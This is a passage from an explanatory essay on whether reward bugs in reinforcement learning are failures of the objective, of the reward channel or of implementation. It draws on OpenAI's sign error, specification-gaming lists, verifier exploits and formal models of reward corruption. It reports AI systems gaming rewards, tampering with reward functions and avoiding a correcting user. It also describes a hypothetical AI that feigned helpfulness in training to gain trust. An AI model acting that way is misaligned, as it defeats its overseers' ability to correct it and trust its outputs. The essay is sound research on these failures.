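The effect is not limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Apparently, the instruction can bring out a useful habit the model already has, and some random updates then strengthen that habit.

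Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of this dataset, so some of the supposedly wrong answers that earned rewards were correct. This is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gain from wrong answers.

A developer can separate these effects from real learning by repeating the run with a coin toss as the reward. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than the coin toss did. Testing on problems newer than the model's training data also helps. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition held after that data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

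## The case for calling a bug a failure of the objective

In all of those training runs, the models learned from the rewards that the code gave them, whatever rule the researchers had in mind. Anyone who classes a reward bug as an objective failure starts from this fact. The argument has three steps:

1. Training makes outputs more or less probable according to the number that the reward code returns. What the designers wrote in a formula or wanted in private has no effect on the weights.
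2. A reward bug changes that number for at least some outputs.
3. A run with the bug therefore optimizes a different function, and that function is the run's objective, whatever anyone meant.

Suppose two teams start from the same model and use the same text excerpts and random numbers. One team wants cheerful text but accidentally leaves a minus sign out of its reward code. The other wants the most offensive text possible and writes its code correctly. If both programs compute the same rewards, the runs end with identical weights, and nobody could tell from the models which team had made a mistake.

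### The sign error as "outer misalignment"

Researchers often divide training failures into outer misalignment, where the objective is wrong, and inner misalignment, where the objective is right but the model learns to pursue something else. In their video script, Writer and Jai classify OpenAI's sign error as outer misalignment.

This label is an odd fit for Writer and Jai's own account of the incident, because nobody in it misunderstood the goal. The label makes sense only if the code is part of the specification, and they seem to see it that way. After describing OpenAI's precautions, they write, "But when the code ran, none of this mattered."

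Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind compiled a public list of systems that gamed their objectives. A copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes the sign error under the title "Text generator", between a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing and one that crashed its tic-tac-toe opponents. In most entries, a system found a loophole, and some of the loopholes were bugs. For example, a program evolved to land aircraft got a perfect score by creating forces so large that the simulator estimated them as zero. In the sign error, the code reversed the score of everything OpenAI's model wrote, so the model had no loophole to find.

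When Krakovna introduced the list in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she required that the system literally satisfy the stated objective. OpenAI's formula gives explicit text a low score, so the text satisfies only the code. The case therefore fits her description only if the code counts as the statement of the objective. But she calls the category "somewhat vague", so the case's inclusion may not reflect a firm view about bugs.

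### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three specifications of an AI system, which Rohin Shah restates in the post *Pop quiz*. The ideal specification is what the designers have in mind, the design specification is the objective they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is the objective that best describes what the system does. One way to classify failures is to call a gap between the ideal and design specifications outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed specifications inner misalignment.

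Shah describes the design specification both as the objective that developers actually use and as their attempt to formalize the ideal. These are normally the same, but a coding error makes them differ. OpenAI's attempt to formalize its wishes was a formula with the correct sign, but the objective it used was the code, which had the wrong sign.

| Design specification | Ideal | Design | Revealed | Resulting label |
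|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code | Cheerful text | Explicit text | Explicit text | Outer misalignment |
| The formula | Cheerful text | Cheerful text | Explicit text | Inner misalignment |

Treating the formula as the design specification suggests the wrong repair. Shah mentions training on more varied situations as a remedy for failures of generalization, which researchers usually count as inner misalignment. More varied excerpts would only have taught OpenAI's model to write explicit text about more subjects. The run needed better feedback, which is Shah's remedy for outer misalignment.

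The code is therefore the better choice. But the scheme then doesn't distinguish mistakes in turning the formula into code from mistakes in choosing the formula. It classifies both a mistyped sign and a badly chosen rule, such as the Lego reward, as gaps between ideal and design.

### Different rewards, same objective

The argument's last step, from a different function to a different objective, does not always hold, because two reward functions can return different numbers and still favour the same behaviour.

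Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which changes to a reward function make no difference for a given purpose. They consider an agent that acts in steps and gets a reward R at each one. Its total is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average total that each policy earns gives a ranking of policies, and the best policy is the one at the top. If the purpose is to find the best policy, two reward functions are interchangeable when they have the same best policies.

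Multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies. If three policies earn 10, 6 and 1 on average, doubling the rewards gives 20, 12 and 2. Negating them gives −10, −6 and −1, so the worst policy becomes the best. A bug that doubles every reward therefore does not change the objective, while a missing minus sign reverses every preference. This holds for doubling only if it applies to the whole reward, including any KL penalty.

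Another harmless change is potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it always preserves the best policies. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the potential of every state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's average changes by the same amount.

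Krakovna's list includes an example without the cancellation. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Suppose each lap took it 4 metres closer and then 4 metres back. Ignoring the discount, a potential based on distance would give it 4 points and then take them away, but without the penalty it keeps the 4 points from every lap. A programmer who wrote the shaping formula correctly and then added a line that turned negative bonuses into 0 would create the same fault by accident.

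For a language model that writes one output per question, this kind of shaping only adds a fixed number to the reward for each question. A bug that gives 3 extra points to every answer to a geometry question, right or wrong, does not change which answers are best.

The same reasoning applies to random verifier errors. They change the average reward to a constant plus J times the correct reward, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If J is positive, the objective is unchanged, so some bugs don't affect the objective. If J is negative, the objective is reversed. If J is zero, there is no objective left because every policy earns the same average reward.

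Other bugs change the set of best policies without adding any that the designers would dislike. The arithmetic verifier that refused correct answers containing `\[` still gave full reward to a policy that always answered correctly and avoided `\[`, so every policy that was best under the faulty code was also best under the correct rule. That was not true of the verifier that accepted anything containing "python", which also gave full reward to a policy that wrote fake programs and got every sum wrong.

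Even so, the test shows only what perfect training could lead to. The verifier that accepted anything containing "let me verify" also fails the test, but that bug did almost no harm in practice.

### Reward bugs in a standard benchmark

Researchers sometimes adopt buggy reward code as the task itself. Gymnasium, a software library that began as OpenAI's Gym, includes simulated robots that learn to walk, run or push objects in the MuJoCo physics engine. These tasks date from 2016, and researchers have used them in hundreds if not thousands of papers, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains them (*Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*). Version 5, which corrected several rewards, came out in October 2024 (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Release Notes*).

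Ant, one of the robots, has four legs and earns 1 point at each step for being "healthy", which mainly means keeping its body between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground. It also earns points for moving forward and loses points for large actions and strong contact forces. Before version 5, the code gave the healthy point at every step, even when the robot was unhealthy, according to the official documentation, Farama Foundation's *Ant*.

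By default, an episode ends as soon as Ant becomes unhealthy, so the bug added only one point per failed episode. A robot that stayed healthy got the same total reward with or without the bug, and the best policy was probably the same. Farama reports that fixing the bug sped up learning, so a bug can noticeably affect training while hardly changing the objective.

In some setups, the penalty for contact forces was always zero because one version of the simulator reported all the forces as zero. This made little difference for Ant. Its penalty is the sum of the squares of 78 force values, each limited to between −1 and 1, multiplied by 0.0005. The penalty can't exceed 0.039 points per step, while Ant earns 1 point per step for being healthy. The same fault affected Humanoid, a two-legged robot, where it could matter more. Under the default settings in Farama Foundation's documentation, Humanoid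 earns 5 points per step for being healthy and can lose up to 10 through contact forces.

In a GitHub discussion of the fault, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, one user asked whether published results from the affected setups could still be trusted. Another replied that comparing scores between simulator versions was pointless, but that comparing methods in the same environment was as valid as any other comparison. A method could still lose in the faulty version and win in the correct one. In another GitHub thread, a user advised installing the same software versions as a paper to be certain of reproducing its rewards.

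In version 4, the maintainers made the contact penalty optional for Ant and switched it off by default, so the official default formula became the one that the faulty setup had already been computing. Version 5 restored the penalty. The library's overview page, Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo*, recommends version 5 as having "the least bugs" but keeps older versions so that researchers can reproduce earlier results.

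The reward code for Pusher's robot arm had a bug that barely affected the objective. The reward depends on how far the arm is from an object and how far the object is from its goal. According to Farama Foundation's *Pusher*, the code before version 5 measured both distances before the robot moved instead of after. In an episode of 100 steps, it counted the starting position, which the arm could not influence, instead of the final one, and the other 99 positions were the same. In an endless episode with a discount of 0.99, the distance terms would add up to a constant plus 0.99 times their correct total, so they would lose 1% of their weight relative to the penalty for large movements.

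Farama left another questionable reward in place. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the code gives a point even on the step when the attempt fails. Version 1.0.0 of the library added an option to withhold that point, but users have to switch it on.

For a benchmark, treating the code as the objective makes sense. Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) accept that when researchers test learning algorithms on Atari games, it doesn't matter whether an agent succeeds through a loophole, because the aim is to see whether the algorithm can achieve the objective it was given. Similarly, a score on the third version of Ant measures performance on whatever reward that version's code computes.

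This is because researchers agreed to share the code as a common task. Nobody at OpenAI had agreed to train for explicit text. Even Farama calls its corrections bug fixes, which implies that the maintainers had in mind a rule that the old code broke.

### A typing slip and a mistaken idea

Calling both the sign error and the Lego reward objective failures puts a typing slip in the same class as a mistaken idea of the goal. The Lego designers chose their reward and could have defended it until they saw the arm flip the block, whereas OpenAI's researchers would have rejected theirs as soon as someone read it to them.

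People who treat the code as the objective can reply that a design mistake and a programming mistake put the same kind of pressure on the model. A designer might believe that every answer containing Python code deserves credit, or a programmer might leave a debugging rule in the verifier that has the same effect. The arithmetic models would collapse into writing fake programs either way. Once someone knows what the reward code does, knowing how the mistake came about doesn't help them predict the result of a run.

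The reply works for prediction, but it does not establish that the objective went wrong, because a sound objective altered by a faulty channel could produce the same rewards. Some researchers also doubt that a reward should serve as a model's goal. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarizes an essay in which Alex Turner criticizes plans to write "what we want" into a loss function and make the AI care only about that.

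### Good feedback or bad feedback

Shah thinks researchers should stop sorting failures into outer and inner misalignment. He described two imaginary cases to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one, an AI system writes changes to software and earns a reward when human programmers accept them. The programmers judge every change correctly during training, but after release the system forces people to spend all day approving useless changes. A majority called this outer misalignment.

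The other case was the same, except Shah added that the system had known it was in training and had written useful code only to gain trust. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment. But the same system can fit both descriptions, so at least one of the labels must have been wrong or premature.

In Shah's view, the scheme of ideal, design and revealed specifications can't settle such cases. The scheme depends on which rewards the programmers would have given in situations that never came up in training, and there are several ways to imagine that. He thinks this is less of a problem when a program computes the reward, since people largely agree on what the code would have returned. The scheme is therefore safer to apply to reward bugs than to human judgement.

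*Outer vs inner misalignment*, a post that Shah discusses, instead distinguishes failures caused mainly by incorrect training rewards from those caused mainly by how the model generalizes. The sign error is clearly a case of incorrect rewards. Shah considers this distinction an improvement but points out that a failure often has no single root cause.

He prefers to discuss the quality of the feedback and the range of the training data. The sign error and the Lego reward both gave bad feedback, so this approach also treats them alike. It gives a different result for a bug that never takes effect. The verifier that accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000 makes no such mistake with whole numbers below 10,000. If every correct answer in the training set is a whole number below 10,000, and the model answers in whole numbers, every reward is correct. Yet the code still computes a different function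 from "reward correct answers", so if the code defines the objective, the objective has changed.

Asking about the feedback gives the better answer here because, as one reader commented under Shah's post, a reward that never occurred in training can't have influenced the model. Someone who argues for treating the code as the objective can account for this by counting only changes to the rewards of outputs that the model produces during training.

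Feedback quality is also a matter of degree. In a reply to a reader, Shah asks how many pieces of bad feedback it takes before a failure counts as outer misalignment. The amount of bad feedback can change during a run, as it did with the "python" verifier.

Whether feedback is good also depends on what the designers want. Suppose a solution includes the step "12 − 6 = 7" but still reaches the right answer. Rewarding it is good feedback if the designers want only right answers, but bad feedback if they also want sound working. The checker's code can be free of bugs in both cases.

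Shah's approach gives only limited support to the view that bugs are failures of the objective. If a program calculates every score correctly but then gives the egg answer the 0 that belongs to the answer next to it, the model also gets bad feedback, even though the reward function is sound.

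## The case for calling a bug a failure of the reward channel

When a program gives one answer the score meant for a neighbouring answer, the reward function is correct but the score has been delivered to the wrong place. The channel reading describes mistakes inside the reward code in the same way. On this view, the run's real objective is the reward the designers wanted, and a bug is interference between that objective and the learner.

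Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalize this view in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their abstract lists software bugs alongside sensory errors as reasons an agent may observe a higher or lower reward than it should. They treat several failures as one problem, including a badly specified reward, a faulty sensor and an agent that hijacks its own reward. In each case, the agent has to optimize the true reward even though its reward data may be corrupt.

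### States, true reward and corruption

The model builds on the Markov decision process, the standard description of reinforcement learning. An agent is always in one of a finite number of states. It chooses an action, and the state and the action together determine the probabilities for the next state. Each state s has a true reward, R_true(s), between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function C, which takes the state and its true reward and returns the number that the agent observes:

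R_obs(s) = C(s, R_true(s))

The true reward is the one the designers intend, and the observed reward is the one delivered to the agent. A state is sound if C returns the true reward unchanged. The agent never sees the true reward. Its regret is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start.

One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower because of a short circuit or a buffer overflow (a bug in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it). Suppose the house has four rooms and the robot can go to any of them and stay there.

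| Room | True reward per step | What the bug does | Observed reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.2 | Nothing | 0.2 |
| Bedroom | 0.6 | Nothing | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | Nothing | 0.8 |
| Shower | 0 | Returns 1 | 1 |

A robot that maximizes observed reward moves into the shower. Over 100 steps, it collects 100 points of observed reward and no true reward. A robot in the kitchen would have collected 80 points of each, so the regret is 80. A developer who watched only the observed total would think the faulty run was better.

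For a language model, a state can be a question together with an output. Several bugs then become short formulas:

- **Sign error:** C(s, r) = −r for every s, or 1 − r on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Parser that rejects a final period:** C(s, r) = 0 if the output ends with a period, and r otherwise.
- **Verifier that accepts anything containing "python":** C(s, r) = 1 if the output contains the word, and r otherwise.

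In OpenAI's 2019 run, only the reward model's score fits this formula. The KL penalty depends on the probability the model gives to an output, so it isn't a fixed reward for a state. The penalty also seems to have reached the learner with the correct sign.

If a verifier makes random errors, C returns its result by chance. *Where the Verifier Fails* cites work from 2025 that models an unreliable verifier as a "stochastic reward channel", so researchers already use the word "channel" when describing ordinary grading mistakes.

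### The score upstream of the sign error

The sign error fits the channel reading especially well because the system computed a sound score before the bug corrupted it. During the faulty run, the reward model that Ziegler and colleagues had fitted to the labelers' choices scored each output in line with the labelers' judgement, and a later operation flipped the sign. Anyone who knew about the bug could have recovered the right score by negating the wrong one. The reward model's raw scores for explicit text were low while training was making that text more common.

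The upstream score only roughly matched what the researchers wanted. In a check of the labels, two of the researchers picked the same one of four continuations 62% of the time, and a researcher and a labeler did so 44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But everyone had agreed about explicit text, and the bug reversed that judgement.

### Why no learner can undo every fault

Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner cannot, in general, notice corruption in its reward channel and compensate for it. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every learner's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any learner could suffer.

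The proof gives each world a twin. In the twin, a room with a true reward of x has a true reward of 1 − x instead, and the corruption function first undoes this change and then does whatever it did in the original:

C_twin(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

In the twin, the kitchen's true reward is 0.2, but the robot observes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The shower's true reward is 1, and the robot observes 1. The robot observes the same rewards in both houses, so it behaves the same way.

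| Behaviour | True reward in the original | True reward in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Stays in the shower | 0 | 1 |
| Divides its time equally between them | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The robot's earnings per step in the two houses add up to 1. If it earns x in the original, its regret is 0.8 − x there and x in the twin. At least one of these regrets is 0.4 or more, half of the 0.8 that the worst possible robot would lose.

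The theorem depends on the assumption that rewards can be corrupted in any way. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, avoid its conclusion by assuming that rewards flip at random, at rates the learner can estimate and correct for.

Other reasonable assumptions are not enough. Everitt and colleagues also consider worlds in which only a few states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Both can still do almost as badly as possible; with ten suspect states, the regret can reach 0.9 per step. The second agent cannot learn which states are corrupt, so it settles on the observed value that seems most promising, which may come from a corrupt state.

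### Cross-checking the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so if the observed reward is too high, no other observation contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is richer data, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. For example, a robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

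Suppose that reports from at most q places are corrupt. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it gets a report from a place that the designers have made safe. It can also learn the reward from reports from more than 2q places (three if q is 1), because a majority vote then gives the right answer.

A verifier can be tested similarly, by grading the same answer in more than one way. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to check answers about mathematical theorems. One researcher independently judged 177 answers and agreed with the programs on 99 of the 101 they had accepted and 74 of the 76 they had rejected. The team audited the verdicts rather than the code because judging the code was slow and largely subjective.

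Independent checks can also repair training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) gave a small language model sequences of digits to replace according to stated rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. The model had already learned from examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. In another run, the team audited about a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to train the model against the wrong ones. After that, 95.2% of its answers were correct.

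Cross-checking fails if every source has the same bug. Three checkers that share a parsing function will all reject the same period, and three that share a wrong answer key will all reject the right answer. A second reward model would not have exposed OpenAI's bug if its scores had passed through the same faulty line of code. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot tell a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

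Agreement can also mislead someone who is looking for broken tests. If programs from every training run fail a test, the test may be wrong, but Zhang warns that five runs sharing one mistaken convention would produce the same pattern. His audit of undeserved rewards needed several revisions, during which the share of those rewards that went to truly wrong programs fell from 69% to 48%.

### Choosing at random among good options

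Everitt and colleagues' other remedy, a "quantilising" agent, needs no extra data. It picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the house robot chooses the bedroom, the kitchen or the shower with equal probability. Its expected true reward is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0) / 3, or about 0.47 per step, compared with 0 for the robot that maximizes observed reward.

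If q of n states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can stay wherever it likes, the best threshold limits the regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. If all of them are, it is 1, which is no guarantee.

The researchers tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and up to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged a true reward of 0.77, although its observed reward was almost the same as Q-learning's. With only one goal tile, its average true reward fell to 0.05.

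The two remedies therefore suit different bugs:

| Bug | Can cross-checking reveal it? | Does random choice among high scores limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| One strange answer that the checker wrongly accepts | Yes, with a different checker | Yes, if many good answers score as high |
| Sign error in the final score | Yes, if the second score bypasses the faulty line | No, because bad outputs have the high scores |
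| Parser that rejects a final period | Yes, with a different parser | There is little harm to limit, because correct answers without the period still score high |
| Wrong answer in a key that every checker uses | No | No, because only the wrong answer scores high |

### Identical experience under both descriptions

Cross-checking relies on information from outside the ordinary reward, and random choice relies on an assumption about how common corruption is. Without either, the learner can't guard against a bug that stays the same, because nothing in its experience reveals the bug.

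If C is deterministic and never changes, the observed reward depends only on the state, so it is an ordinary reward function. In the robot's case, it gives 0.2 for the hall, 0.6 for the bedroom, 0.8 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one could define the model by two reward functions, the true one and the observed one, and treat corruption as the difference between them.

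Under the objective reading, the robot's reward function is R_obs. Under the channel reading, it is R_true, and C alters its output. Both readings imply the same observations, updates and final weights, so no measurement of the learner can show which is right.

Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for verifiers. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and perhaps some wrong ones. They also assume a complete training record, which includes every prompt, answer and verdict, and the model's weights, probabilities and updates. The record has the same probability distribution whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong, so a monitor that reads only this record will raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

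A sudden change in the rewards doesn't settle the matter either. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game with two buttons, only one of which pays a point. After four rounds, the scorekeeper's reports reverse. The buttons may have swapped, or the scorekeeper may now be reporting the opposite of each result. Both explanations predict the same reports forever, but one independent record of what a round paid is enough to decide between them.

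Even with such a record, the diagnosis can be wrong. Nik Khah gave the records to language models and required a one-letter verdict with no written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B recognized a false scorekeeper every time, but it also called an accurate scorekeeper false in 38% of cases where nothing had changed and 58% of cases where the buttons had swapped. A monitor with this bias would catch broken reward code but also report bugs in correct code.

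Choosing between the two descriptions requires evidence from outside training, such as the design note, the instructions to labelers, the history of code edits, or how the programmers react when someone shows them the faulty line. What outsiders know about OpenAI's error is mostly of this kind. Two runs with identical numbers could therefore receive different diagnoses, which is a problem for the channel reading as an account of what happens to the model. This matters less to someone repairing the system, because the documents show which line to change.

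The argument covers only bugs that always give the same output to a question the same score. If a program gives each output the score of whichever neighbour finished first, the same output may get 10 points in one episode and 0 in another. A reward function that depends only on the question and the output can reproduce only the average of these scores. If the checker is deterministic, a developer could detect the fault by searching the training record for identical outputs with different scores.

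### Corruption without tampering

The phrase "channel failure" may suggest that the model interfered with its own reward. Everitt and colleagues (2019) call that reward tampering, in which an agent inappropriately influences the reward function, the feedback that trains the function, or the information the function receives.

In *REALab* (2020), Kumar, Uesato and colleagues built a simulated environment in which the agent can affect the mechanism that produces its feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains that the environment stores a reward as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushes one block changes the stored value.

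A sign error can occur without any tampering by the agent. OpenAI's code would have reversed the score of the first output, before the model had learned anything. The 2017 formal model of reward corruption fits this case well because its corruption function is fixed. The researchers left open what happens when the agent's actions can change that function.

Everitt and colleagues give an example that contains both kinds of fault. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the reward settings by standing on certain tiles. The initial mistake exists whatever the agent does, whereas avoiding the user or using the tiles would be tampering. An agent that maximizes observed reward changes the settings so that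 both objects earn points, and then collects both.

Some protections against tampering can preserve a bug. Suppose the agent judges all future events by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from rewriting the function to get higher scores. If it also considers how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user, keeps the faulty function and gathers rocks. If it ignores that effect, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. Neither design detects the mistake, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preventing tampering still leaves the problem of specifying a good reward.

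### A model that learns to trigger a bug

A model can also learn to trigger a bug that is already in the code. Whether this is tampering depends on what triggering the bug does. In some versions of Super Mario, certain sequences of moves make the program run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues class this as tampering with the reward function. They also imagine a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, which is tampering with the function's input. But an agent that only visits states to which the code gives too much reward, without changing the code or the input, has not tampered.

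By this test, the arithmetic models that learned to write "python" did not tamper. The verifier read their real output and applied the same faulty rule throughout the run. The corruption function never changed, but the models produced more and more outputs that it affected. The model that copied the hints did not tamper either, for the same reason. A submitted program that overwrote the file where the checker stores its results would be tampering, even though a programmer's failure to protect the file had made it possible.

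An existing bug does not always make correctness fall. In simpler simulations, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness and reward both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning, although the reward kept rising. The designers' mistake was the same each time, so the reward channel alone does not fully explain the results.

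The boundary between triggering and tampering is also partly a matter of interpretation. According to Everitt and colleagues, one can't identify tampering with a reward function from a standard Markov decision process alone, because someone has to decide which part of the environment counts as the reward function. In the shower robot example, suppose that standing in the shower makes a program overwrite the memory that holds the reward function. If the designers had assumed that this memory was safe, stepping into the shower could count as tampering. If the water instead only disturbs the sensor's reading, the fault is in the function's input. The 2017 paper calls both versions a sensory error.

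### Rewards that exist only in the designers' heads

A channel can corrupt only a signal that exists. In the boat race, according to Everitt and colleagues, the true reward might be the boat's final position or its finishing time, "depending on the designers' intentions". No program had computed either one for the learner, yet their 2017 model treats the difference between this unwritten reward and the game's score as corruption. If an unwritten intention counts as a signal, every bad reward is a channel failure, including the one for stacking Lego blocks. Calling a bug a channel failure then no longer distinguishes a programming mistake from a bad idea about what to reward. Treating the code as the objective has the same weakness.

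The best reply is that a stated rule can determine the correct score before any program computes it. Given the rule "reward correct answers" and an answer key of 7, the egg answer deserves the full 10 points. The rewritten answers in *Where the Verifier Fails* support this, because they prove a verifier wrong without requiring a guess about what the designers wanted. On this view, the Lego reward was not a channel failure, because its code followed the stated rule.

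But a rule that determines a score is different from an operation that later alters it. In OpenAI's run, the reward model produced a sound score and another operation reversed it. When a parser rejects a correct answer because of a period, the first score is already wrong, and the rest of the code delivers it unchanged. If the parser counted as part of the channel because it takes in an answer and returns a score, the whole of any reward function would count too, since it does the same.

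The reply also depends on the designers having a precise scoring rule. If they never decided which forms of an answer are acceptable, there is no correct score for the parser to corrupt.

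## The case for treating implementation errors as their own category

Anyone able to compare OpenAI's reward formula with the code that ran that night in 2019 would have found that the signs differed, which is enough to show that the code was wrong. They would not need to decide whether cheerful text is worth training for, or whether the failure belonged to the objective or the channel.

The argument for a separate category starts from the fact that a critic can show a reward bug is an error by comparing the code with the rule the designers stated. That comparison would not have exposed the Lego reward, whose code did exactly what its rule required. To criticize that reward, someone has to argue about what the designers wanted or should have wanted.

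Both rival readings can lose this difference, because each can put the sign error and the Lego reward in the same class.

### The right product, built right

Software engineers have distinguished validation from verification for decades. In 1984, one of them, Barry Boehm, expressed the difference as two questions, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. Developers validate a program by asking "am I building the right product?" and verify it by asking "am I building the product right?"

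A program can pass one check and fail the other. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, describes an order-processing project whose programmers wrote beautifully structured code but put too little effort into defining what the system should do. The finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the clumsy manual system it replaced. The Lego reward failed in the same way. OpenAI's sign error was the reverse case, because the plan was sound but the code did not carry it out.

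Verification and validation also need different evidence. A programmer who has the formula can verify reward code without seeing the trained model. Grading rewritten answers whose correctness is already known, as in Xin's audit, is also verification. But OpenAI's researchers were validating the reward when they read the copied summaries and disagreed with the labelers who had preferred them, a judgment they could not have made from a formula.

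### Faults that do no harm

Reliability engineers use more exact terms. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

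In OpenAI's run, the fault was the bad edit to the code, and the errors were the reversed scores in the computer's memory. Which event counts as the failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The reward program failed when it output its first wrong score, and the training project failed when it produced a model that wrote explicit text.

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The sign error broke the specification, while the Lego reward met a specification that was inadequate. This supports distinguishing the two, but only as different ways for a service to fail.

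A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant. The checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 has a dormant fault as long as every answer it grades is a whole number below 10,000. An error can also stop before it does any damage. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) planted up to 23 kinds of fault, such as zeroed rewards and out-of-date observations, in the data crossing the link between a simulated environment and the program that trains the agent. In 12 runs with a simulated hopping robot, the fault changed one observation that the learning algorithm never used, and the final weights were identical to those of a clean run. Gou and Lu still count these as real faults, because the data on the two sides of the link differed.

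They could find such faults without knowing anything about the goal, by keeping a record on each side of the link and comparing the two step by step. On the three tasks where they did this, the comparison caught all 585 faulty runs and flagged none of the clean ones. Learning curves were much worse evidence. When a fault affected no more than 10% of the values, checking for a minimum improvement in reward caught at most one faulty run in ten. In Pendulum, where the rewards are penalties and 0 is a perfect total, replacing every reward with zero made the training log show a perfect score, although the trained policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

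The method checks the reward that arrives against the reward the environment sent, so it can't detect errors made inside the environment. If the environment's code computes a reward with the wrong sign, both records contain the same wrong number. Finding that error requires a separate statement of the correct score, which has to come from the designers. The case for a separate category is therefore easiest to make for delivery faults, such as scores attached to answers they weren't computed for. For other faults, the case depends on how well the designers stated the scoring rule.

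### Slips and planning mistakes

Psychologists make a similar distinction between kinds of human error. Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) separates slips, in which people do something they did not intend, from mistakes, in which they do what they intended but the intention was wrong. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) describes slips as failures in carrying out a plan and mistakes as failures of the plan itself, and it calls forgetting a step a lapse. A cook who reaches for the sugar and picks up the salt has made a slip, while one who believes the cake needs a cup of salt has made a mistake.

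Deleting a minus sign is a slip, and forgetting to remove a model's reasoning before scoring its answer is a lapse. The Lego reward was a planning mistake, and the tolerance that lets 10,001 pass for 10,000 probably was too. A small relative tolerance suits decimals but not counts, so using one for counts matches a type of mistake Reason describes, in which someone applies a good rule where it does not fit.

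People usually recognize their own slips more easily than their planning mistakes, because after a slip they still have the right plan in mind and can see that the result does not match it. After a planning mistake, the result may look just as they expected. One practical test for reward code is therefore to show its designers the line and ask whether they meant to write it that way. A programmer who chose the tolerance would say they did.

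The psychological distinction doesn't exactly match the definition of a reward bug. Suppose one person writes a design note asking for a penalty on answers longer than 500 words, and the programmer who implements it reads this as 500 tokens. The programmer wrote what they meant to write, so the error is a planning mistake rather than a slip. The code still contains a reward bug because it departs from the stated reward.

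### Where fault studies put the reward

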